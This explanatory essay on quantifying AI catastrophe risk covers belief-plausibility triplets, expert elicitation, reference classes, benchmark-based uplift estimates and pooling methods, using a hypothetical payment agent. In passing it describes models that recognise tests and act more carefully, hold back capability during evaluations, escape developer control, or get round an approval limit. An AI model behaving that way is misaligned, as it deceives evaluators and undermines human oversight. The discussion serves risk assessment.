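Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. You could also give a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the Belief, the weight of evidence for a claim, which is 1/6 because only one side is known to have a star. The upper bound is the Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. It is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between the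 bounds is due to ignorance about the three unseen sides.

Belief in an event and Belief in its opposite don't have to add up to one. If a witness who is reliable 80 per cent of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the jury has 80 per cent Belief in Mustard's guilt. The other 20 per cent is ignorance rather than Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

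Lohn writes such judgements as triplets: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three parts add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A probability can then be calculated from the first two parts:

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Two experts who both give a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe may mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no ignorance, so the Plausibility is also 25 per cent. The other might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent. A government might reasonably prepare for the danger in the first case and pay for research in the second.

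However, the second expert's figure depends heavily on the formula, which extends the ratio found in 0.4 per cent of the evidence to everything else. Under another common rule, which splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be almost 50 per cent. The example shows that one probability can hide different levels of ignorance, and that a mostly ignorant expert has no obvious probability to report.

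Triplets can also help show where people disagree. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and concerned experts put it at 25 per cent. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 per cent, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned experts. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for triplets, though, and the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

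### Combining sources that conflict

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. The analyst multiplies every part of one source's triplet by every part of the other's, discards the products of parts that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to add to one.

In Lohn's example, one expert gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another gives [0.20, 0.80, 0]. They contradict each other when one is right about catastrophe and the other about no catastrophe:

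$$K = 0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.29$$

The two experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Dividing each weight by $1 - K$, or 0.71, gives a combined triplet of [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The combined Belief in catastrophe is lower than either expert's because each provides separate evidence against it. If both had relied on the same articles, the rule would count that evidence twice.

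Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. This gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and raises the Plausibility of catastrophe from 4.2 to 32 per cent. If the analyst assumes from the start that whatever the experts didn't assign to catastrophe was ignorance, the Belief is 32 per cent and the Plausibility is 100 per cent. All of these results come from the same two statements, "15 per cent" and "20 per cent", so an analyst who uses this method has to ask the experts what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 per cent.

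Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1 per cent to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also assigns 1 per cent to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule discards the contradictory combinations and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

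Defenders answer that each doctor has ruled out the other's diagnosis, and that ordinary probability leads to the same conclusion from those inputs. If the analyst instead treats each doctor as only 90 per cent reliable and assigns the rest to ignorance, the Belief in a tumour falls from 100 to about 1 per cent, while meningitis and concussion get 47 per cent each. This seems a good answer to Zadeh, but it means that a small judgement about reliability can decide the outcome. Lohn accepts that the choice of rule matters, that strange results can occur, and that no rule is always best.

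### Does a decision need a single number?

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, has argued that the definition of risk should refer to uncertainty instead of probability. Lohn agrees that a single probability mixes up how likely an event is with how much anyone knows about it. Lohn still wants governments to ask for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

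Bayesians, who use probabilities to express degrees of belief, reply that a decision needs a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent. An assessor who reports a Belief of 0.5 per cent and a Plausibility of 60 per cent hasn't said whether to buy it. Whatever the company decides, it will act as though the chance were above or below 2 per cent.

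The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same reasoning on a larger scale in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He notes that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. He is too uncertain to defend any particular view of the total risk, but the calculation depends only on the change in risk. Someone still has to estimate that change, which may be no easier than estimating the total.

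Bayesians also deny that probability hides ignorance, because a distribution can show it. Suppose one person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. Another has a bent coin that nobody has tossed, and considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next toss. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the first person's estimate stays at about 50 per cent, but the second's rises to 80 per cent, and this larger shift reflects the second person's ignorance.

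Lohn objects that assessors rarely have grounds for choosing the shape of a distribution. In the bent coin example, another standard way of representing ignorance about the coin's bias puts the probability of another head after three heads at 87.5 per cent instead of 80. That difference is small and would shrink with more tosses, but for an event with no past data, the shape may determine most of the answer.

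Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had less practice with them, and that experts still have to quantify things nobody knows. High ignorance also makes almost any claim plausible. "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "AI will prevent a catastrophe" can both have a Plausibility of 99 per cent, so a government can't use the measure to decide which of two poorly understood dangers to deal with first.

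### The argument over p(doom)

This dispute became public in September 2026. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), it began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People in the industry call such a figure p(doom).

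Hubinger's statement named an outcome and a period, but others soon misstated the period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the statement correctly but then described the risk as "by 2030". The Irish Times used the same deadline in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4 per cent.

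Shendruk's main complaint is that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, since nobody has measured anything. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that such numbers can help people compare and update their own beliefs, but objects that the public hears "10 per cent" from a senior researcher and assumes that it rests on evidence and expertise. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that people assume this because most probabilities they meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. You would probably be angry if your financial adviser gave your savings a 0.05 per cent chance of disappearing and later admitted to having guessed, even if the guess was sincere.

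Gold wants researchers to warn people without using numbers. But "a small but serious chance" could mean 1 per cent to one reader and 20 per cent to another. Valentine considers this wording and others, including a full explanation that there are no good models. He finds that the vague versions don't convey the estimate, and that people don't quote the careful ones in full.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years, and on another occasion a risk of more than 50 per cent. The second figure has no time limit, so the two may not conflict. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton recently called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He seems to find catastrophe very plausible but to have little direct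 evidence about how likely it is. A triplet would express that position better than a percentage.

Numbers have the advantage that people can check them. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a researcher on forecasting, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes, starting with a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. The accuracy of the forecasts for smaller disasters may show how far to trust the rest, including any forecast of extinction, which nobody can usefully score.

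What one person may reasonably believe can also differ from what a government should act on. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence, so that people who begin with different opinions can agree on a verdict. Cotra is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for the view that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. The comparison explains why two people could accept the same estimate but disagree about whether to base a law on it, though it doesn't show that such estimates are wrong.

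### Matching the form to the decision

For the payment agent, bands are enough when the assessor has a hundred pathways and wants to choose which ones to study. At that stage, the difference between a chance of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 is not important. The assessor should record the odds along with the risk level, and keep any pathway close to the cut-off.

Choosing a safeguard usually requires a probability. If a 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers cost $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss, it would be worth its cost only if the annual chance of that loss were above 2 per cent. A company that put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 could reject the hold without paying for a more precise estimate. A band between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 includes 2 per cent, so more precision would be worth paying for.

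A distribution helps the company decide whether to test before buying the hold. Suppose the assessor thinks the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, so without a test the company should buy the hold. A test that revealed the true figure would have a 50 per cent chance of showing that the hold was unnecessary. The company would then save the $2 million price of the hold and accept an expected loss of $0.1 million, an expected gain of $1.9 million. The test is therefore worth up to $950,000. If the assessor were sure that the chance was 5 per cent, the test would be worth nothing.

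If a regulator or insurer sets a maximum probability, the number to compare with it is the upper bound of the defensible range, because the average can be below the limit even when the range extends far above it.

Belief and Plausibility are most useful when the evidence is so thin that a probability would mainly reflect the assessor's starting assumptions. A board knows it should pay for research if it hears "almost no evidence that this will happen, and almost none that it won't", but not if it hears only "25 per cent". If the board must decide that day, it should still ask the assessor for a probability and for the reasoning used to derive it from Belief and Plausibility.

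## Estimating a step from thin evidence

Suppose ten companies have each run an agent much like the payment agent for two years, and none of these agents has caused a loss of more than $100 million in a year. Those 20 deployment-years without such a loss make some high values for its probability hard to believe, but they don't show that the probability is zero.

### What a clean record shows

If the event has probability $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of 20 clean years is $(1-p)^{20}$. That is about one in a million if $p$ is 50 per cent, but 82 per cent if $p$ is 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

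$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, here 15 per cent, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound falls slowly. By a formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), bringing it down to 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, so the ten companies would have to run their agents for another 28 years. Even if the true rate were only 0.5 per cent, the chance of 299 clean trials would be just 22 per cent, so the trials would usually fail to establish the 1 per cent bound.

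An upper bound is not a best estimate. For that, the assessor needs a prior, which is a distribution expressing how likely each possible rate seemed before the data came in. Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. After $s$ events in $n$ trials, it gives the next trial a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{22} \approx 4.5\%$$

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent, and gives

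$$\frac{s+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1} = \frac{0.5}{21} \approx 2.4\%$$

These are the same two methods that gave 80 and 87.5 per cent for the bent coin.

Both results are weighted averages of a prior rate and the observed rate, a form that *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) sets out for failing equipment. If the prior rate is $v$ and counts for as much as $u$ years of data, then

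$$\text{estimate} = \frac{uv + s}{u + n}$$

Laplace's rule has $v = 0.5$ and $u = 2$, and the Jeffreys prior has $v = 0.5$ and $u = 1$. When there are no events, $s$ is zero and the numerator comes entirely from the prior. More years without a loss lower both estimates, but Laplace's stays about twice the Jeffreys estimate. After 2,000 such years, they would be 0.05 and 0.025 per cent. Losses bring the ratio between the estimates closer to one. Two losses in 20 years would give 13.6 and 11.9 per cent.

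Neither starting point is realistic, since both imply a 50 per cent chance of a $100 million loss in the first year. Fullwood, Erdmann and colleagues (1977) objected to the same estimate for reactor shutdown systems, calling it "hardly an appropriate estimate for a reliable system". Statisticians also disagree about which default to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's. A default that puts still more weight on the extremes can bring the upper bound for 20 clean trials close to zero.

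Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using what the assessor already knows. In their example, radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. They instead start with an average rate of 0.15 per cent for the new agent and a 95 per cent chance that its rate is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.11 per cent.

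That is a large drop for so little evidence. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78 per cent chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The drop comes mostly from the shape of their prior, under which the new agent is very probably almost harmless but possibly much worse than the old one. Knowledge of a similar product is a better starting point than 50 per cent, but the assessor should try more than one shape of prior.

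Using the upper bound "to be safe" can also lead an assessor to underestimate a risk. One baby was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder. Using the average of a distribution based on expert advice gave 5.3 per cent. Similarly, an assessor who deliberately overestimates how often the payment agent's fraud monitor raises false alarms will take a real alarm less seriously.

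These figures for the payment agent assume 20 independent trials. If the ten agents run on the same underlying model, a new kind of fraud might defeat either all of them in the same year or none. In the extreme case there are only two trials, one for each year, and the upper bound rises from 14 to 78 per cent. The assessor should also ask whether anyone would have heard about a loss, since the client may prefer to keep quiet.

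### Choosing what to compare with

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough for their frequency to serve as a starting point. When equipment has no recorded failures, data from similar equipment often give better results than a default prior (Atwood, 2014). Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. According to an article in AI Frontiers, insurers can rely on past losses when the future resembles the past or when past events are alike enough to generalise from, but terrorism in the early 2000s met neither condition.

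The cases in a reference class should share the mechanism that causes the harm. "AI products" is a poor class for the payment agent because most of them can't move money, so we would learn almost nothing from a thousand chatbots with clean records. Ordinary payment software is a better class because it sends money automatically and can repeat an error thousands of times, although it doesn't take instructions from a stranger's email. Fraud against human clerks is also useful because it shows how often thieves try to redirect payments and how often they succeed when no AI is involved. The assessor should choose the class before calculating the answer, and count the cases where nothing went wrong as carefully as the disasters.

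Near misses add some evidence, but their size is more informative than their number. Suppose the 20 deployment-years included eight runs of wrong payments that someone stopped in time. The Jeffreys prior gives a 5.6 per cent chance (0.5 divided by 9) that the next run won't be stopped in time. With 0.4 runs a year, the yearly chance is about 2.2 per cent, almost the same as the 2.4 per cent estimated without near misses. If the worst run reached $90 million before a manager noticed, the clean record was largely luck, but if none passed $50,000, the safeguards seem to work early.

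Jackson and colleagues report that near misses with AI are poorly documented. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US government database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which aviation staff report safety problems. Such a database could improve the record of near misses, as long as companies report them.

Two defensible reference classes can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose ordinary payment software has a record of 400 product-years with one loss above $100 million. The Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 1.5/401, or 0.37 per cent a year. The assessor adjusts this for the main difference between the agent and ordinary software, which is the agent's vulnerability to forged emails. If forged emails seem likely to cause as many large losses as everything else combined, the rate doubles to about 0.75 per cent. The class of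 similar agents gives 2.4 per cent. The 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers is worth its cost above 2 per cent, so the company should adopt it if the estimate is based on similar agents, but not if it is based on ordinary payment software.

The assessor should report both, with the counts behind them and the reason for each adjustment. Equal weights give an average of about 1.6 per cent, but an average alone would hide that the decision depends on the choice of class. It is more useful to tell the company that the hold is worth buying only if the similar agents get more than about three-quarters of the weight. That much weight seems excessive here, because their 2.4 per cent depends heavily on the Jeffreys prior's unrealistic starting point.

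Another option is to use the software rate as the prior and the agents' record as the data. If the 0.75 per cent is given the same weight as 40 years of data, the estimate is 0.5 per cent. But someone who thinks agents fail in entirely different ways from ordinary software wouldn't accept that prior, and 20 years without a failure are too few to show whether they are right.

### From a baseline to uplift

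In SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline for each number in a scenario, which is its value when attackers use little or no AI. They draw on base rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. To test the review, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test was sensible, but it involved only one expert and three errors, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

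The method has no natural baseline for harms that can't happen without AI, such as a system escaping its developer's control. For other harms, the baseline is getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. Researchers may then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI.

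SaferAI next connects the steps to key risk indicators, mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. It looks for benchmarks that researchers respect, that resemble the step, and that the best models are still far from completing. It prefers a few realistic tasks to thousands of multiple-choice questions, because experts have to imagine what success on each task would mean.

The researchers then need to order the tasks by difficulty. Some benchmarks already provide a way to do this. For example, Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, records how long the fastest human team took on each. For other benchmarks, an AI model ranks the tasks in three ways: by scoring each one separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. A points system combines the three rankings, and human experts rank the tasks as a check. From the final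 list, the researchers choose about five tasks spread evenly from easy to hard. If two of these would test the same skill, they replace one with a task next to it on the list.

Each chosen task defines a capability level. Experts suppose that an AI model solves that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate how probable the step would be if attackers had that model.

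For example, suppose thieves without AI have a 10 per cent chance of persuading a company to change a supplier's bank details. A benchmark has 50 tasks, and for models that can solve everything up to the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th, the experts answer 10, 12, 18, 30 and 36 per cent. A new model gets as far as the 34th task. That is four-tenths of the way from the 30th to the 40th, so interpolation gives

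$$18 + 0.4 \times (30 - 18) = 22.8\%$$

The uplift for this step is about 13 percentage points. The experts estimate the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage in the same way, since AI might change those more than it changes the chance of success. Murray and colleagues skip the uplift for steps with a baseline above 85 per cent, because raising the probability to 100 per cent would increase it by less than a fifth.

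This method lets the assessor get an estimate for a new model from its score, without calling the experts back. But the straight line between two levels is a guess. If the skill that matters does not appear until the 38th task, the right answer for our model is nearer 18 per cent than 23. The assessor also has to assume that a model which solves a hard task can solve every easier one, but real models may fail in the middle of the list and succeed near the end. And the experts have given no estimate for abilities beyond the 50th task, which a model that solves all 50 may have.

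### How far a score predicts harm

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for many models, not because they predict harm best. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues considered benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and inadequate for estimating how likely it is to be used or what the consequences would be. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of how well benchmark scores have predicted events, but the reasons behind it are good.

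When the leading models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. A score can also mix several abilities. Two agents might each get 70 per cent on an invoice-handling test, one because it misreads tables and the other because it accepts forged letters as genuine. The second would be much easier for a thief to exploit, even though the scores are the same.

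A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If the payment agent is more careful with obviously invented suppliers, it will look safer in tests than it is in real use. More generally, Murray and colleagues warn that if tests don't bring out a model's full abilities, because the testers make too little effort or the model holds back, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

A good benchmark score may instead exaggerate what a model could do against a real company, because the controlled conditions usually include a clear goal and no defender who notices the attack and responds. Jackson and colleagues welcome more open-ended tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which come closer to real conditions. Since some of these errors lower the estimate and others raise it, an assessor can't fix them all with one safety margin.

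Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which fixed tasks a model can do | Cheap and easy to repeat on new models | May not resemble the real task |
| Red-teaming | What harmful behaviour specialists can draw out of a model | Testers can follow up on what they find | Costly, and applies to one model |
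| Uplift study | How people perform with and without AI | Measures the difference directly | Costly, and soon out of date |
| Incident report | Harm that has happened outside the laboratory | Includes real attackers and defenders | Few cases, often with AI's part unrecorded |

An uplift study comes closest to measuring the quantity SaferAI wants, but its volunteers may differ from criminals in skill, patience and motive. Incident reports avoid that problem, but according to Jackson and colleagues, companies tend to publicise successes and not failures, estimates of losses vary widely between sources, and databases of software weaknesses typically don't record whether AI played a part. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean less harm or less reporting.

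It makes sense to use expensive uplift studies to check estimates that are cheaper to produce. If a study tested a model at the 34th task and found that AI raised success from 10 to 14 per cent, the curve that predicted 23 per cent would need redrawing. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before the results of such studies come out. One of their models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise once AI masters a certain benchmark, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. Even then, it would be hard to tell which AI model caused the rise, because the AI models and the attacks are changing at the same time.

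### Arguments from inability

Sometimes the assessor can avoid most of this by showing that something essential is missing. If a step can't happen without a prerequisite $C$, then

$$P(\text{step}) = P(C) \times P(\text{step} \mid C) \le P(C)$$

Suppose the client's bank rejects any transfer above $10,000 from the payment agent unless a person signs it. The agent then can't make large transfers without approval unless somebody changes that rule. If there is a 2 per cent chance of that within the year, the pathway's first step has a probability of at most 2 per cent, and the assessor doesn't need to know how capable the agent is. This cap holds only if the step requires the rule change. If the agent could also pay from a second account with no limit, the assessor has to add the chance of that route.

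An argument from a missing skill is weaker. Suppose the company says that the agent couldn't get round its own approval limit even if it tried, because it failed all 50 times that testers asked it to. The upper bound on its success rate is then about 6 per cent per attempt, which is too high to be reassuring if the agent has a thousand opportunities a year. To keep the yearly chance below 10 per cent, the success rate would have to be no more than about one in 10,000 per attempt, and showing that from tests alone would take more than 28,000 attempts without a success. The argument is more convincing if the agent also fails at much easier versions of the task, since it would then need to improve considerably before it became dangerous. But an assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests missed the skill can't use them to put the cap below 5 per cent.

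Models also tend to gain the skills they lack. Suppose getting round the limit is about as hard as the 40th task on a benchmark, the present model gets as far as the 34th, and each of the last two releases moved up by six places. The argument that the model can't get round the limit may then hold only until the next release. A new tool or more computing time could make this argument fail sooner. The assessor should therefore list the changes that would make it fail and test again whenever one occurs. The bank's limit doesn't depend on the model's skill in the same way, but a client who finds the signatures inconvenient could quickly remove it.

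The company can test only its own model, but a thief may use another one. Wisakanto and colleagues cite an analysis that found openly available models only slightly behind closed ones. If so, an ability that no public model has today could reach criminals soon after a company first develops it, so an upper estimate of what thieves can do has to allow for models the assessor has never seen.

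## Estimating a step from expert judgement

Records and tests aren't enough to estimate every step. For the payment agent's third step, the assessor needs the probability that automatic checks miss a run of bad transfers from an agent that the client has authorised to move large sums. That may never have happened at any bank, but fraud specialists can still give an informed estimate. If the assessor asks them in a meeting, though, the most senior person will probably speak first and the others will adjust their estimates to match.

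### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Murray and colleagues describe. Each expert first studies the evidence and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasons for them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the assessor combines the second estimates into one.

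Suppose five specialists privately estimate the probability of the third step. A bank's fraud investigator says 30 per cent and the others say between 4 and 6, so the average is 10. In the discussion, the investigator explains that the software compares each transfer with the account's past behaviour, so a large theft looks normal if the agent has made large payments for months. Another specialist points out that the bank also caps the daily total, which the investigator had forgotten. The five then make new private estimates of 22, 18, 15, 15 and 10 per cent, an average of 16. If the first round had not been private, the investigator might have heard four colleagues say 5 per cent and kept quiet. The private second round let the others change their minds without having to do so in public.

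IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and they revise their answers until these stabilise. In IDEA, the experts can talk to each other and don't have to agree.

Comparing the reasons behind estimates can show that people read the question differently. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated a ransomware study with language models in place of the human experts and found a persistent gap between the models' estimates and the experts'. The written reasons showed that the question did not make clear which conditions to assume. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates became consistent.

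SaferAI also gives its experts simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, and has superforecasters question their reasoning. The same group works on the whole risk model, because estimating one step helps them estimate the next.

### Four questions for each number

Under the protocol, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, and states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The more usual method fixes the confidence in advance, for example by having experts give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value. People tend to make such ranges much too narrow.

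Murray and colleagues say that the four questions reduce overconfidence. The main evidence is *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In three studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology used the four questions to predict quantities such as rates of infectious disease. Their ranges, converted to a common confidence of 80 per cent, contained the true value 68 per cent of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but less so than experts in earlier research. Two of the studies also compared the four questions with the fixed-confidence format. The four questions did moderately better, but the plausible size of the advantage ranged from almost nothing to large.

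The conversion is simple. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 10 per cent, with limits of 4 and 20 per cent and 60 per cent confidence. To get a 90 per cent range, the assessor multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60:

$$10 - 1.5 \times 6 = 1\%, \qquad 10 + 1.5 \times 10 = 25\%$$

This stretching is only a convention, and it can fail near zero. It would have turned a lower limit of 2 per cent into −2 per cent. SaferAI avoids the problem by fitting each expert's answers with a curve that stays between 0 and 100 per cent.

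### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

So far every expert counts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* to give more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten test questions whose answers the assessor knows and they don't. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above the 95th.

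The model scores how far the observed shares $s_i$ depart from these expected shares $p_i$. With $N$ test questions, it calculates

$$2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and converts the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score. Suppose that for one expert, ten true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. The calibration score is about 0.83. For a second expert they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten lie outside a range that should hold nine. The score is about 0.002.

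The model then multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Since the first expert's calibration score is about 460 times the second's, narrower ranges would hardly raise the second's weight. A few experts often end up with nearly all the weight. Luck also affects the scores when there are so few questions. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more out of ten.

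Researchers disagree about whether this weighting improves on a plain average. Weighting nearly always does better when the same test questions are used to set the weights and evaluate the result, but that is hardly a fair test. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and checked the combined forecast against the answer to the omitted question. Across 14 studies, weighting had no significant advantage. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against weighting, because removing a question raises the scores of the experts who got it badly wrong.

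Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used 80 per cent of the questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Weighting did better than a plain average in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. It did worse on calibration alone, but scored higher overall because its ranges were much more informative. That trade-off may suit a company choosing between two pump designs, but it is less attractive to an assessor whose main fear is false confidence about a rare disaster.

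### What could serve as test questions for AI

A test question needs an answer that the experts don't know and can't look up, and it should require the same knowledge as the real question. For the payment agent's third step, a bank could supply unpublished figures, such as the share of last year's fraudulent transfers that each check missed. For steps that depend on AI's abilities, the assessor could use unpublished benchmark results or uplift studies. The assessor could also ask for forecasts of events in the next few months, but would have to wait to score them.

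Experts should estimate quantities or rates rather than the probability of a single event. If an expert gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent for the chance of a single event, and the event happens, nobody can tell whether the true probability was inside the range.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows the promise and limits of such questions. Forty-six specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test in 2025 found that a model already had. An assessor could reasonably give less weight to forecasts of AI progress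 from those who got this wrong. The error is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of their 0.3 per cent estimate, which depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and what stops them. Test questions are easiest to find for AI's abilities, but the most uncertain steps often concern how people will use them.

SaferAI weights its experts equally. Without good test questions that seems right, since the obvious substitutes, such as seniority or fame, measure something else.

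### Combining answers that differ 250-fold

Equal weights still leave a choice of how to average. Take the two groups that Lohn compared, with the sceptics at 0.1 per cent and the concerned experts at 25. The arithmetic mean is 12.6 per cent. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75}} \approx 0.0183$$

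Odds of 0.0183 are a probability of 1.8 per cent, a seventh of the arithmetic mean. The 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers is worth its cost if the probability of the payment agent's top event is above 2 per cent. If these were two experts' estimates of that probability, the choice of average would determine whether the hold was worth buying.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is right and the assessor has no idea which. There is then a half chance that the risk is 25 per cent, so the combined estimate must be at least 12.5 per cent, however low the other expert's estimate is. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both experts have judged the same evidence and each has made an error that is as likely to be a factor of ten too high as too low. Lohn recommends its general form, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same articles.

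The two methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose evidence arrives that should multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten. The estimates become 1 and 77 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 39 per cent. If the assessor had averaged the original estimates first and then multiplied the odds of that average by ten, the answer would have been 59 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer in either order.

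The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low estimates, and the arithmetic mean is too sensitive to very high ones. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would barely have moved, but the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.06 per cent. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts say. If one of two experts says 25 per cent, the arithmetic mean cannot fall below 12.5 per cent, however low the other estimate is.

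Extreme estimates have little effect on the median, but it depends on which experts are invited. If ten experts say 0.1 per cent and eleven say 25 per cent, the median is 25 per cent. If a sceptic who says 0.1 per cent replaces one of the eleven, the median falls to 0.1 per cent.

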